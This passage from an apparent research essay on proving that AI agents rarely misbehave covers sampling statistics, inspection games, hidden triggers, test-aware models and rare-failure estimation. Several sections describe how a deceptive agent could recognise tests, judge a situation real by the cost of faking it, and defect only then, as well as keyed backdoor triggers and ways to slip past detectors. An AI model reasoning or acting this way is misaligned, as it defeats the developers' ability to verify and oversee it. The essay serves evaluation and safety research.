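| Violation succeeds | 5/9 | 1/3 |
| Inspector catches a violation | 2/9 | 0 |
| No violation | 2/9 | 2/3 |
| Inspector's average payoff | −2/3 | −1/3 |
| Other side's average payoff | +1/3 | +1/3 |

The announcement halves the inspector's loss and leaves the other side no worse off. Without it, an inspector who expected compliance in the first period would do better to save the inspection for the second, but the other side could foresee this and violate in the first. An inspector who has promised to follow a roulette wheel that the other side can check will inspect one time in three, even when expecting to find nothing. At exactly 1/3, the other side has no preference between complying and violating, so the inspector can make compliance the better choice by raising the probability very slightly.

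Announcing the schedule also helps when inspections can raise false alarms. In Avenhaus' model, a false alarm harms both sides. If the inspector were sure that the other side was complying, inspecting would only risk a false alarm, so the inspector would stop and the other side could cheat. Full compliance is therefore not stable. It becomes stable if the inspector always inspects and credibly announces in advance how many false alarms the checks will risk.

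Diplomats have complained that models of inspection assume any country might cheat. *Inspector Leadership* (1996), a chapter in a book on verification, accepts that inspected parties comply in the vast majority of cases and says inspectors should take this into account. Avenhaus replies to the complaint that nobody can show that compliance is a country's best choice without working out what the country would gain by cheating. A developer who plans for misbehavior by an agent that is probably harmless could give the same reply.

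To commit, that developer would have to fix the share of tasks it reviews, choose those tasks at random, and keep to that share even after months of clean results. A strategic agent would expect the developer to cut reviews at that point, because that is when cutting them looks most sensible. The commitment can deter the agent only if the agent knows about it and believes it.

### Counting nuclear material

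The IAEA inspects stocks of nuclear material to check that nobody has diverted any to weapons. A plant's operator declares what each container holds, and inspectors check a random sample. A diverter who has falsified some containers wants the sample to miss them all. This differs from testing an agent because the stock is finite and inspectors never need to check the same item twice.

Let N′ be the number of items, k the number falsified, and β the chance the inspectors will accept of missing all k. If they check n items, each falsified item escapes with probability 1 − n/N′. The chance that all of them escape is approximately (1 − n/N′)^k. Setting this equal to β gives

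n ≈ N′(1 − β^(1/k)).

With a β of 10%, the approximation gives about 369 checks for 1,000 items if 5 are falsified, and 900 if only 1 is. Checking a finite stock takes fewer checks than the coin-toss model implies. At the same confidence, that model requires 460 independent trials to exclude a failure rate of 5 in 1,000, and about 2,300 to exclude 1 in 1,000. Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, found that the approximation exceeds the exact sample size by at most three items in every case relevant to safeguards.

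Inspectors don't know k, so they calculate it from the amount of material that would matter. An IAEA technical manual (1982) gives the example of a fuel plant with 12,000 items, each holding 20 kg of uranium. A diverter who wanted 1,500 kg would have to empty at least 75 of them. With a β of 5%, the inspectors need to check 470 items. If k is large, the formula is close to N′·ln(1/β)/k, which for a β of 5% is the rule of three with k/N′ as the failure rate. This approximation gives about 480 checks.

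The diverter would do best to falsify as few items as possible, each by as much as possible, except that an empty container is easy to spot, perhaps just by tipping it. Taking a little from many containers makes each falsification harder to see but gives the inspectors more of them to find. Suppose a quick check detects only discrepancies of more than a fifth of the contents. To stay below that, the diverter would have to take material from at least 375 items, and the inspectors could then find one by measuring 96 items more precisely. Lu, Sanborn and Teichmann, in *An Integrated Approach for Multi-Level Sample Size Determination*, extend this method to several levels, using more sensitive instruments on smaller samples.

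Spreading the diversion around the plant doesn't help the diverter either. The IAEA manual divides the plant's stock into seven groups and calculates a sample for each as though the whole 1,500 kg would come from that group. In one example, a diverter who takes material from five groups has at least a 30% chance of escaping detection in each, but only a 4.4% chance of escaping in all five. The manual compares these samples with the game-theoretic solution, in which the diverter chooses the best way to spread the material and the inspectors choose samples to keep the chance of escape low. The sample sizes are close, at 470 and 479 checks for the first group.

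The method becomes laborious when a violator needs to tamper with only one item. Avenhaus and Krieger describe stores of spent reactor fuel with 80 to 190 sealed casks. Each cask holds 19 fuel elements, and a single element contains about 8 kg of plutonium, roughly the amount at which the IAEA can no longer exclude the possibility of a bomb. Someone diverting plutonium needs to break only one seal, so the chance of finding the broken seal is the share of seals that inspectors check. Each seal takes about five minutes to check, and a one-day visit leaves two or three hours for checking. In a store of 100 casks, inspectors can therefore check 24 to 36 seals, which gives them a 24% to 36% chance of finding the broken one.

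The same arithmetic applies to reviewers who search the records of an agent's finished tasks. If 10 million tasks include ten defections, the reviewers have to check about 2.1 million for a 90% chance of finding at least one. If there is only one defection, they have to check 9 million. Randomly reviewing slightly more than 1% of tasks could be enough to deter that defection if the penalty were 99 times the gain, provided that the agent knew about the reviews and the reviewers recognised every defection they saw.

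## When does the calculation stop applying?

The sample sizes so far are correct only if each test task is a separate piece of evidence about the agent that will go into use. This requires that the trials are independent, the agent stays the same, the test tasks resemble real ones, and the agent behaves the same way on both. If the trials are correlated, the developer has less evidence but can estimate how much is lost, whereas if the agent recognises tests, even a very long clean record may be no evidence of how it behaves in use.

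### Correlated trials

Suppose the developer has only 100 prompts and runs each of them 100 times. That still makes 10,000 trials, but runs of the same prompt tend to turn out alike. Statisticians measure the likeness with the *intraclass correlation*, ρ, which is the share of the total variation in results that comes from differences between prompts:

ρ = variance between prompts / (variance between prompts + variance within prompts).

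For a rare failure, ρ is roughly the probability that a prompt that has just failed will fail again when rerun. ρ is 0 for an agent that defects at the same low rate on every input, and 1 for an agent that always defects on one input in a million and never on the rest.

To allow for the correlation, the tester divides the number of trials by the *design effect*, which is 1 + (runs per prompt − 1) × ρ. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) traces this correction to Kish's work on surveys in 1965. With a ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 10.9. The 10,000 trials are then worth about 917 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.03% to 0.33%:

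| Intraclass correlation | Independent trials that 100 × 100 runs are worth | Upper bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.03% |
| 0.01 | 5,025 | 0.06% |
| 0.1 | 917 | 0.33% |
| 0.3 | 326 | 0.92% |
| 0.5 | 198 | 1.5% |
| 1 | 100 | 3% |

Extra runs can't make up for a shortage of prompts, because each prompt counts as at most 1/ρ independent trials, however often the tester repeats it. With a ρ of 0.1, 100 prompts count as at most 1,000 independent trials. The same limit applies to repeated judgements by an AI judge. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that, on one benchmark, ten judgements of the same item by the same model counted as 1.07 to 1.81 independent judgements.

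The budget is better spent on more tasks. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) shows that, with 400 runs, testing 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than testing ten tasks 40 times each. But different prompts can be correlated too, because benchmark authors often write many of them from one template. Kaur calculates that with 25 prompts per template and a ρ of 0.1, a benchmark's effective sample size is only about 29% of its nominal size.

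Kaur also warns that dividing by the design effect is an approximation, because the formula describes the variance of the results, while the bound depends on the chance of seeing no failures. Several patterns of failure can produce a ρ of 0.1, and they give different bounds for the 100 prompts. If a few prompts fail about a tenth of the time and the others never fail, the bound is 0.30%, the highest that this correlation allows. If the prompts' failure probabilities follow a beta distribution, as in the model Kaur prefers, the bound is about 0.13%. If a tenth of the failures come from prompts that always fail and the rest are spread evenly over all the prompts, it is 0.03%. Dividing by the design effect gives 0.33%, which is slightly too cautious even in the worst case, so it is a reasonable default.

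The tester can't estimate ρ from a clean record, because the record contains no variation, and so has to borrow a figure from some other behaviour. Mustahsan and colleagues found values between 0.30 and 0.77 for agents on GAIA, a benchmark of tasks that need reasoning and tools. Those figures are for correct answers rather than misbehaviour, but they suggest that 0.1 could be too low. If ρ is 0.5, the 10,000 trials provide less evidence than 200 independent ones would.

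### Testing again after a failure

A system that fails one task in 1,000 has a 37% chance of passing a test that requires completing 1,000 tasks without a failure. If the developer can take the test four times, the chance of at least one pass is 84%. A pass on the fourth attempt looks the same as a pass on the first, so anyone judging the result needs to know about any earlier attempts.

A developer who limits the number of attempts in advance can correct for them. To keep the overall risk at 5% with four attempts, each one has to meet a 98.75% confidence level. Excluding a rate of 1 in 1,000 then takes about 4,380 clean trials instead of 2,995.

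In practice, developers usually try to fix the problem before they test again. Littlewood and Wright (1997) studied this case in *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software*. One of them had taken part in discussions about the emergency shutdown software of a nuclear reactor. The software could fail on at most one demand in 1,000, and 4,602 demands in a row without a failure were enough to show this with 99% confidence. One proposal was that after a failure, engineers should repair the fault and run the same test again. This seemed cautious because the successes before the failure would not count.

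Littlewood and Wright showed that it is not always cautious, because it also ignores the bad news. A failure on the first demand suggests that the software is poor. Their first rule counts every demand, including those before the repair, and asks how many are needed in total for the same confidence despite one failure. The answer is 6,635. Their second rule sets a different target, a 99% probability that the next 46 demands will all succeed, which also takes 4,602 demands if none fails. With one failure, it takes 9,229:

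| When the first failure occurs | Further clean demands needed to bound the failure rate | Further clean demands needed to predict 46 successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1st demand | 6,634 | 9,228 |
| 1,000th | 5,635 | 8,229 |
| 2,033rd | 4,602 | 7,196 |
| 4,602nd | 2,033 | 4,627 |

The first rule requires a shorter retest after a late failure, while the second always requires a retest longer than the original test. Littlewood and Wright prefer the second rule for safety-critical systems, partly because it predicts future performance directly.

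Neither rule assumes that the repair lowers the failure rate, since nobody knows how much of that rate the fault accounted for. But both assume the repair doesn't make the system worse. Littlewood and Wright admit that a bad repair could do unlimited damage and leave that case unsolved.

This gap is serious for AI models because further training can adjust numbers throughout a model, whereas an engineer who repairs an ordinary program can see which lines have changed. Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, published in February 2026 about its model Claude Opus 4.6, warns that even a little fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) can change how well a model is aligned. The company therefore expects nearly every newly fine-tuned model to need at least a partial new audit. It exempts small patches that use less than 5% of the original fine-tuning computation, if there is good reason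 to expect no change in the relevant behaviour.

A developer who retrains an agent after a defection should start a new count of clean trials, because the old trials were of a different model. The defection is still evidence about the process that produced both models. Retraining may also have taught the agent to behave well only on tasks like the one where it was caught, so the new trials should include different tasks.

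### Triggers that rarely appear in tests

Even if the agent doesn't change and the trials are independent, the test tasks may differ from real ones. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that its makers rarely tested in snow, bought by someone who lives where it snows all the time. In a *black-box* evaluation, the tester sees only a system's outputs, not its internal workings.

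Let ε be the probability that a test input contains a trigger, δ the probability that a deployed task does, and L the extra harm when the trigger is present, on a scale from 0 to 1. The tester runs m random test inputs and estimates the average harm per task in use. Srivastava proves that for any method of estimation, there is a case in which the expected error is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m.

The proof compares a model that has the trigger with a safe model that behaves identically whenever the trigger is absent. With probability (1 − ε)^m, no test input contains the trigger, and the two models produce the same record. The tester must then give the same estimate for both, although their true harm rates differ by δL. An estimate halfway between the two is wrong by δL/2 for each model, and moving it closer to one makes it worse for the other. (Srivastava's proof uses a looser step, which is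 why the formula has a quarter instead of a half.)

Suppose a model has a trigger that always leads to harm and appears in one test input in a million but in 1% of deployed tasks. Over 10 million deployed tasks, this model does harm in 100,000, while a safe model does none. After 10,000 test inputs, a tester's estimate of the number of harmful tasks will be off by at least 25,000 on average for one of the two models. Reducing this minimum error to about 1,200 takes 3 million test inputs, the same number that the rule of three gives for finding the trigger with 95% confidence.

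A tester who chooses each input based on earlier answers may do no better. Srivastava constructs a model whose triggers are scattered among the possible inputs as if at random, so every new input has the same small chance of hitting one. In another construction, someone with a cryptographic key can set off the trigger every time, but a tester without the key has practically no chance of finding it.

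The result depends on the strong assumption that the dangerous model behaves exactly like a safe one whenever the trigger is absent. Someone who deliberately plants a trigger can aim for this, but bad behaviour that emerges from ordinary training may well appear in weaker forms in similar situations. When Anthropic re-created its cybersecurity incidents with extra clues that the attack was unauthorised, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked less often, so its behaviour did not depend on a single all-or-nothing trigger. Srivastava acknowledges that the proofs use worst-case models and do not imply that typical models have such triggers.

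The other main assumption, that the tester has no access to real tasks, is often false. Developers have records of how people used earlier models, and many run a pilot before a full release. If the test inputs are a random sample of real tasks, ε equals δ, and a trigger that is common in use will soon turn up in the test. With 10,000 such inputs, the formula's minimum error is at most about 92 tasks in 10 million, compared with 25,000 in the example.

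People may use a new model for different things, though, so old records may not match its real tasks. Kaur points out that a clean test record then puts no limit on the failure rate in use unless the developer assumes something about how the test and the real tasks are related. For example, the developer could assume that no kind of task is more than ten times as common in use as in the test. The failure rate in use is then at most ten times the rate in the test, so the bound from 10,000 clean trials rises from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000.

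Kaur compared the prompts in two safety benchmarks with 9,089 queries from real users. By two measures, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The benchmarks therefore do not represent ordinary use, but they could still resemble what real attackers send.

### Testing suspect situations more often

A developer who suspects a particular trigger can include it in tests far more often than it occurs in use. Suppose one task in 10,000 gives the agent access to passwords it doesn't need, and the developer suspects that the agent defects only on those tasks. One defection per million tasks overall would then be a defection on 1% of the tasks with passwords. The developer can rule out a rate that high, at 95% confidence, by running 299 of those tasks without a defection. An ordinary random sample would need about 3 million tasks.

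In general, if the suspect situation makes up a share w of deployed tasks and the agent completes n trials in it without defecting, the situation adds at most

3w/n

to the overall defection rate. The developer has to know in advance what the situation is, how common it is and how to reproduce it realistically. If it is ten times as common as the developer thinks, the true bound is ten times as high.

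These trials don't measure how the agent behaves in the rest of its work. To bound the overall defection rate, the developer also has to test ordinary tasks, and if 10,000 of those trials are clean, the overall bound is again about 3 in 10,000. Oversampling greatly reduces the work of ruling out a trigger that someone has thought of, but it doesn't help rule out unanticipated ones.

The engineers who tested the reactor software had a good list of the situations it might face. Littlewood and Wright describe how the engineers divided the demands into scenarios, such as a pipe break that causes a loss of coolant, and gave a probability to each scenario and to details like the size and location of the break. AI developers have no comparable list of what people might ask an agent to do, but software can help them search for suspicious cases. OpenAI's LASER tool, for example, combines simple classifiers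 with reasoning models to find the data most worth using in safety evaluations.

Skilled attackers can also concentrate a test on the situations that matter. Kaur considers a campaign in which an expert tries to provoke harmful behaviour and adapts to the model's answers. If such campaigns succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, a single unsuccessful campaign reduces the odds that the model is dangerous by a factor of nine. A benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. But if the campaigns succeed against 85% of acceptable models instead of 10%, an unsuccessful one reduces the odds by only a third.

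The whole campaign counts as one trial, even if the expert sends a hundred prompts, because each prompt depends on the earlier answers. To find out how often campaigns succeed against dangerous models, the tester needs a *positive control*, a model known to have the dangerous behaviour. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report the success rate. Even a measured rate will be too high if the agent recognises the campaign as a test and the control model did not.

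### Tests that the agent recognises

Suppose an agent that defects at rate p in use defects in tests at only a fraction c of that rate. A clean record then limits cp, the rate in tests, to 3/n, so the upper bound on the rate in use is

p ≤ 3/(nc).

| Defection rate in tests, as a fraction of the rate in use (c) | Upper bound on the rate in use after 10,000 clean trials | Defections this allows, on average, in 10 million tasks |
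|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 3,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.06% | 6,000 |
| 0.1 | 0.3% | 30,000 |
| 0.01 | 3% | 300,000 |
| 0.0003 or less | No useful bound | Up to all 10 million |

Suppose an agent defects c times as often in tests as it does in use. If the developer knows that c is 0.1, running ten times as many tests makes up for the difference. If c is zero or unknown, no number of tests is enough. To measure c directly, the developer would have to know how often the agent defects in use, which is what the tests were supposed to find out.

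The value of c depends on what the agent does when it is unsure. If it recognises 90% of tests and otherwise behaves as it does in use, c is 0.1. A more careful agent might defect only when convinced that a task is real. If one real task in ten convinces it but only one test task in 10,000 does, c is 0.001, and the developer needs 1,000 times as many trials.

*AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* (Fadelli) describes a study by researchers in India who gave ten language models a rule and told them either that someone might monitor their answers or that nobody would. The models followed the rule more often when told they might be monitored, by about 5 to 50 percentage points depending on the model. The gap also varied with the value they had to set aside to follow the rule, such as sympathy, so one model can have a different c for each kind of behaviour. The study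 used mostly older models and told them outright about the monitoring, so it shows how much such a belief can change behaviour but not how often models form it in practice.

*Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) summarises work by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research in which removing a model's awareness of the test reliably increased its misbehaviour. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they remarked on a test. A model can notice a test without acting differently because of it, so the share of tests it recognises is not enough alone to work out c.

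Models can also behave worse in tests than in use, which would make c greater than 1. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a November 2026 study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who tested whether six models respect warnings and compared the results with similar situations from real use of Codex. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. In their reasoning, the models mentioned being in an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

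The models' behaviour depended heavily on what they thought the test was for. They respected the warnings in 61.3% of the runs where they correctly guessed its purpose, but in only 22.8% of those where they thought it was checking whether they could resist malicious instructions, presumably because they took the warnings for an attack. The researchers matched test cases to real ones only approximately, and six models are a small sample. Still, the study shows that recognising a test doesn't necessarily make a model look safer. A strategic agent would try to pass, so recognising the test would be more likely to make it look safer than it is.

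### Anthropic's case for a limited effect

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* says the biggest challenge for the company's alignment assessments is that a model might reliably recognise tests and act differently in them. Claude Opus 4.6 reasoned openly about whether it was in training or a test about as often as its predecessor, Opus 4.5. Anthropic says this had a "moderate effect" on the model's behaviour, mainly on its willingness to help with misuse or harmful instructions. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), by the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that a preview version of Opus 4.5 was occasionally unsure whether it was in a safety test but rarely certain.

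Anthropic gives several reasons for thinking that test recognition was not hiding serious problems in Opus 4.6. It ran most of its important evaluations both normally and with the model's internal activity adjusted to suppress its belief that it was being tested. It also studied real use inside the company and in a pilot with outside customers. Anthropic's earlier models had not changed in major safety-relevant ways between testing and deployment, and problems that appeared in use had generally shown up in tests first. Opus 4.6 also made careless errors, such as accidentally deleting files, and Anthropic doubted that a model this careless could consistently hide an aim across many tests.

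These are good reasons to think that c is not close to zero for fairly common behaviour, but they are much weaker for an agent that defects once in a million tasks. The comparison between tests and use covers problems frequent enough for people to notice, and an agent that rarely defects needs to be careful only on those few occasions. Anthropic treats rare misbehaviour in untested situations as a remaining risk and relies partly on other safeguards to contain it. It also tested whether Opus 4.6 could plan to misbehave so rarely that tests would miss it, but had no confidence in the results because it had not managed to elicit the model's best performance.

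According to Ivanov, in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, Apollo Research tested Opus 4.6 before its release and cited its strong awareness of evaluations as a reason they could not properly assess the model's alignment. Anthropic itself became more cautious later in 2026. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic accepts in a newer risk report that models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe.

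### What would a convincing test cost?

The essay *If This Were a Test, How Much Would It Cost?* argues that an AI agent can estimate how likely a situation is to be real by asking how much it would cost to fake and whether any tester would pay that much. If no tester would, the situation is probably real. The argument assumes an agent that is capable, has harmful aims, plans ahead and knows roughly how developers test models. Such an agent would behave well by default and act on its aims only when a convincing fake would be too expensive.

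A message that offers an AI control of a country's nuclear weapons takes a minute to write, so a cautious agent would treat the offer as a test. But an outsider could hardly afford to fake the position of an agent that helps to build the next generation of AI inside a leading company, with access to its research and computers. The essay's central conjecture is that the situations where an agent could do the most damage are often the most expensive to fake. If so, c in the formula would be lowest where a defection matters most.

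In an essay written with Tomáš, Vojta considers several responses. Developers could limit what an agent can find out, but they would have to do so in real use as well as in tests, and many valuable tasks need a lot of information. They could also ask the agent not to investigate whether a situation is real, and treat a refusal as a warning sign. But some tasks reveal so much that even a well-meaning agent would become confident that they were real.

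Vojta thinks the most promising response is to test agents on the tester's own real work. To test whether a model would sabotage an AI company's research, an academic would have to invent the company, while a real AI company already has the data and the tasks. For everyday work such as coding, this greatly weakens the argument, because a developer can reuse real tasks for little more than the cost of running the agent. It helps less with rare, high-stakes decisions, because the tester has to prevent real consequences without making the situation look artificial.

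One reader objected that an agent can't know when a test is taking place. What looks like an opportunity in 2026 might be a simulation run in 2032, when faking it has become easy, and the tester could rewind the simulation whenever the agent noticed a mistake. Vojta replied that testers would have to rewind a complex simulation constantly, and sometimes wouldn't know what had made the agent suspicious. An agent that acted on a real opportunity in 2028 might also prevent the later test. The argument is still a conjecture, since nobody has a formal account of how much more effort a convincing test takes as the task gets more complex.

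Even perfectly realistic tests would not solve the problem of random defection. Vojta notes that with one such test before every real task, an agent that defects at random would still have about an even chance of defecting on a real task before it was caught in a test.

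## Can rare failures be predicted before one is seen?

The rule of three counts every clean trial the same, whether the agent had almost no chance of failing or a one-in-fifty chance. A tester with access to a language model's word probabilities can learn more from a trial by calculating how likely a particular harmful answer was, even if the model gave a harmless one. Researchers have used these probabilities to estimate failure rates too low for an ordinary test to measure.

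### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, start from each query's elicitation probability. Much of the risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a larger deployment will include riskier queries than the test did. The riskiest of 1,000 test queries is roughly a top 1-in-1,000 query, while a deployment of 100,000 will probably include a top 1-in-100,000 one. The method forecasts how risky that query will be:

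1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test query.
2. Convert it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to them, with ln n on the other axis, where a query's rank is "top 1 in n".
4. Extend the line to the size of the deployment and convert the score back to a probability.

A straight line in these units means that −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose the top 1-in-100 query has an elicitation probability of one in a million and the top 1-in-1,000 query has one of 1 in 10,000. Then −ln p falls from 13.82 to 9.21, a factor of 1.5, and the line continues as follows:

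| Rank of the query | −ln p | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 13.82 | 0.0001% (measured) |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 9.21 | 0.01% (measured) |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 6.14 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| Top 1 in 100,000 | 4.09 | 1.7% (forecast) |
| Top 1 in 1 million | 2.73 | 6.5% (forecast) |

Averaging the probabilities along the whole line gives an overall failure rate of about 1.3 in a million, close to the rate in the running example. A test that ran 1,000 of these queries once each would find no failures about 99.9% of the time, and would then give an upper bound of 3 in 1,000 on the failure rate. The forecast of about 13 failures in 10 million queries is far more informative if it is right. But over nine-tenths of those failures come from the riskiest thousandth of queries, where the line is almost entirely extrapolated. If the measured failure probability of the top 1-in-1,000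 query had been 1 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for the top 1-in-100,000 query would be 0.03% instead of 1.7%.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics about the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three types of distribution. For one of them, the Gumbel distribution, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel by analogy with how a model's errors shrink with more training. The analogy is loose, so the main evidence for the method is how well it forecasts.

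### How accurate are the forecasts?

The main experiment used requests for instructions on making or handling 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A Claude model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers calculated the probability that each query would draw one specified harmful answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku or their base models. This calculation takes a single pass through the model and no sampling. They used evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest of these probabilities in separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

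On average, the forecasts missed by 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, missed by 2.4, or a factor of 250. Jones and colleagues' method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve. Its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, so some of the others must have been very far off. Increasing the evaluation set from 100 queries to 1,000 cut the method's average error by 0.68 orders of magnitude, but the bell curve's by only 0.08.

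A model can give the same harmful information in many different answers, so the researchers also ran a smaller experiment that counted any answer containing a key term. They sampled between 100 and 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku. The predictions were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of 1.5. With so few samples, this accuracy applies only to behaviour that is fairly common on the riskiest queries.

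Jones and colleagues also tested for power-seeking, self-preservation and attempts by a model to copy itself elsewhere. They wrote 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions from a developer, for example to act as a medical assistant) and gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions with one misaligned option each. Their forecasts of the highest probability of choosing that option were off by 0.05 on average, against 0.12 for the bell curve. In the cases that matter most, where no prompt in the evaluation set made the misaligned option the more likely choice, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18 respectively, so the advantage was much smaller. These figures pool all three kinds of behaviour, and the researchers warn that answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what a model does in open-ended work.

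The paper also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, and the deployments in its experiments were at most 1,000 times as large as the evaluation set. Going from 1,000 queries to the 10 million tasks in the running example is a 10,000-fold increase. The method should extend to billions of queries, according to the paper, but nobody can check such a forecast before deployment without running the huge test it is meant to replace.

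Pernice and Aranguri suggest in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* that the regular pattern may come more from how harmful the prompts in a dataset are than from how a model's outputs vary in a given situation. If so, a new set of prompts could produce a different line for the same model. Wording also matters a great deal. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful question 25 times, without trying to trick the target model. For one question about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 rose from just under one in a million to 19% with the worst rewording.

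Angell and colleagues then used 30% of the 7,725 reworded questions to predict the worst risks among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This was easier than forecasting risks in a large deployment, since the second set was only about twice the size of the first and a random split would put versions of the same question in both.

### Sampling from a worse model

Forecasts of this kind need an elicitation probability for each query, and measuring a probability of one in a million by repetition takes millions of runs. *Importance sampling* can make this much cheaper. The tester draws runs from an altered version of the model that fails more often, then gives each failure a smaller weight to undo the alteration. If P(x) is the probability that the original model produces output x, and Q(x) is the probability for the altered one, the estimate from k runs is

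failure rate ≈ (1/k) × the sum of P(x)/Q(x) over the runs that failed.

Suppose the original model fails once in a million runs and the altered one fails once in ten, with every failing output 100,000 times as likely as before. Then 1,000 runs of the altered model will produce about 100 failures, each with a weight of 1/100,000. The weights add up to about 0.001, and dividing by the 1,000 runs gives the original model's failure rate of one in a million. Seeing 100 failures from the original model would take about 100 million runs.

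The method can give a badly wrong estimate if the alteration misses a kind of failure. Suppose half of the original model's failures are of a second kind, which the altered model produces no more often than the original does. In 1,999 tests out of 2,000, none of these failures will appear, and the estimate will be about half the true rate. In the other test, a single failure with a weight of 1 will raise the estimate to about 1 in 1,000, which is a thousand times too high. The estimates are right on average, but a developer who runs the test once will almost certainly get one that is too low.

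Angell and colleagues make the altered model by *activation steering*. They record a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) on safe and unsafe examples, take the difference between the averages, and add a multiple of it to the activations as the model writes. To keep the altered model close to the original, they can blend the two models' word probabilities or switch back to the original after the first few words. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but took 10 to 20 times fewer runs, and 500 runs were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000.

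Changing the model's weights, the numbers learned in training, gives a larger gain. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) train a copy of the model to make the event more likely, and hold it closer to the original whenever the importance weights become too uneven. Unlike steering, this doesn't require examples of the failure. For events with probabilities between one in 10 million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even after accounting for training the copy. With 128 runs per estimate, the 95th-percentile error, averaged over the rarest events, was around a factor of 16.

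Those events were simple, such as whether certain words appear in the output, and the researchers chose them because they could establish the true probabilities independently. The models were also small: GPT-2 Small, with about 120 million parameters, and a version of Gemma-2, with about 2.6 billion. An agent's run is much longer than the texts in such tests, and its weight is the product of the ratios for all its words, so small differences between runs can become enormous differences in weight. If the altered model makes each word of a failing run 1% more likely, a 1,000-word run becomes about 21,000 times as likely.

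Pernice and Aranguri work with word probabilities rather than weights. They blend the probabilities of Qwen 3 4B with those of a version whose tendency to refuse has been removed, and measure how often each blend complies with a harmful request. The logarithm of that rate falls roughly in a straight line as the blend approaches the original model, so they extend the line to the original to estimate its compliance rate. In their tests, the method matched ordinary sampling at identifying the prompts with which Qwen would comply at least once in 100,000 runs, and it needed up to 30 times fewer runs. It also beat importance sampling. The tests measured how well the method sorts prompts into two groups, which is easier than getting each rate right. Pernice and Aranguri also say that the straight line is only an observed pattern and may not hold elsewhere.

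The rule of three's 3/n bound applies only to runs of the original model, so these savings don't reduce the number of trials it requires. Excluding a failure rate of one in a million still takes 3 million clean trials of that model. If an altered model completes 3,750 runs (one 800th as many) without a failure, the original's failure rate could still be far above one in a million, because the alteration may have made failures rarer or left their rate unchanged.

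### Approaching a failure in steps

Another technique breaks a rare event into a series of more likely stages. A one-in-a-million event, for example, can be split into six stages, each with a one-in-ten chance once the previous one has been reached. The tester runs a few hundred inputs, keeps the 10% that came closest to the failure, makes small changes to those, and repeats. Multiplying the fractions kept at the six stages gives the overall probability.

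Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, applied this to models they could reach only through prompts and answers, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They used as few as 200 runs to estimate how often a model writes an extremely long answer. The inputs were sequences of words generated from random numbers, using another model's vocabulary. The estimates are useful for comparing models but, according to the paper, do not measure how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

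This method works well for answer length because a tester can tell when an answer is nearly long enough. Many of the most important failures have no such intermediate stages. An agent either deletes the database or doesn't, and for most runs that end without a deletion, a tester can't tell how close the agent came.

### Estimates from the model's internals

The Alignment Research Center wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophe without finding any input that causes one. It argued in 2024 that a deceptively aligned agent, which will sometimes mistake a test for real use, should have a higher probability of catastrophe on test inputs than a benign agent, which could cause one only by accident. Both probabilities may be far too small to measure by sampling, but a rough estimate could still tell the agents apart. If the probabilities were one in a trillion for the deceptive agent and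 one in 10^30 for the benign one, an estimate could be wrong by a factor of a million and still distinguish them.

The argument depends on an automatic detector that recognises catastrophic actions. If the detector wrongly flags some harmless actions, and benign agents take those actions more often than deceptive agents slip up, the two kinds of agent will look the same. If an agent knows of a catastrophic action that the detector has no chance of recognising, it can take that action without raising the estimate.

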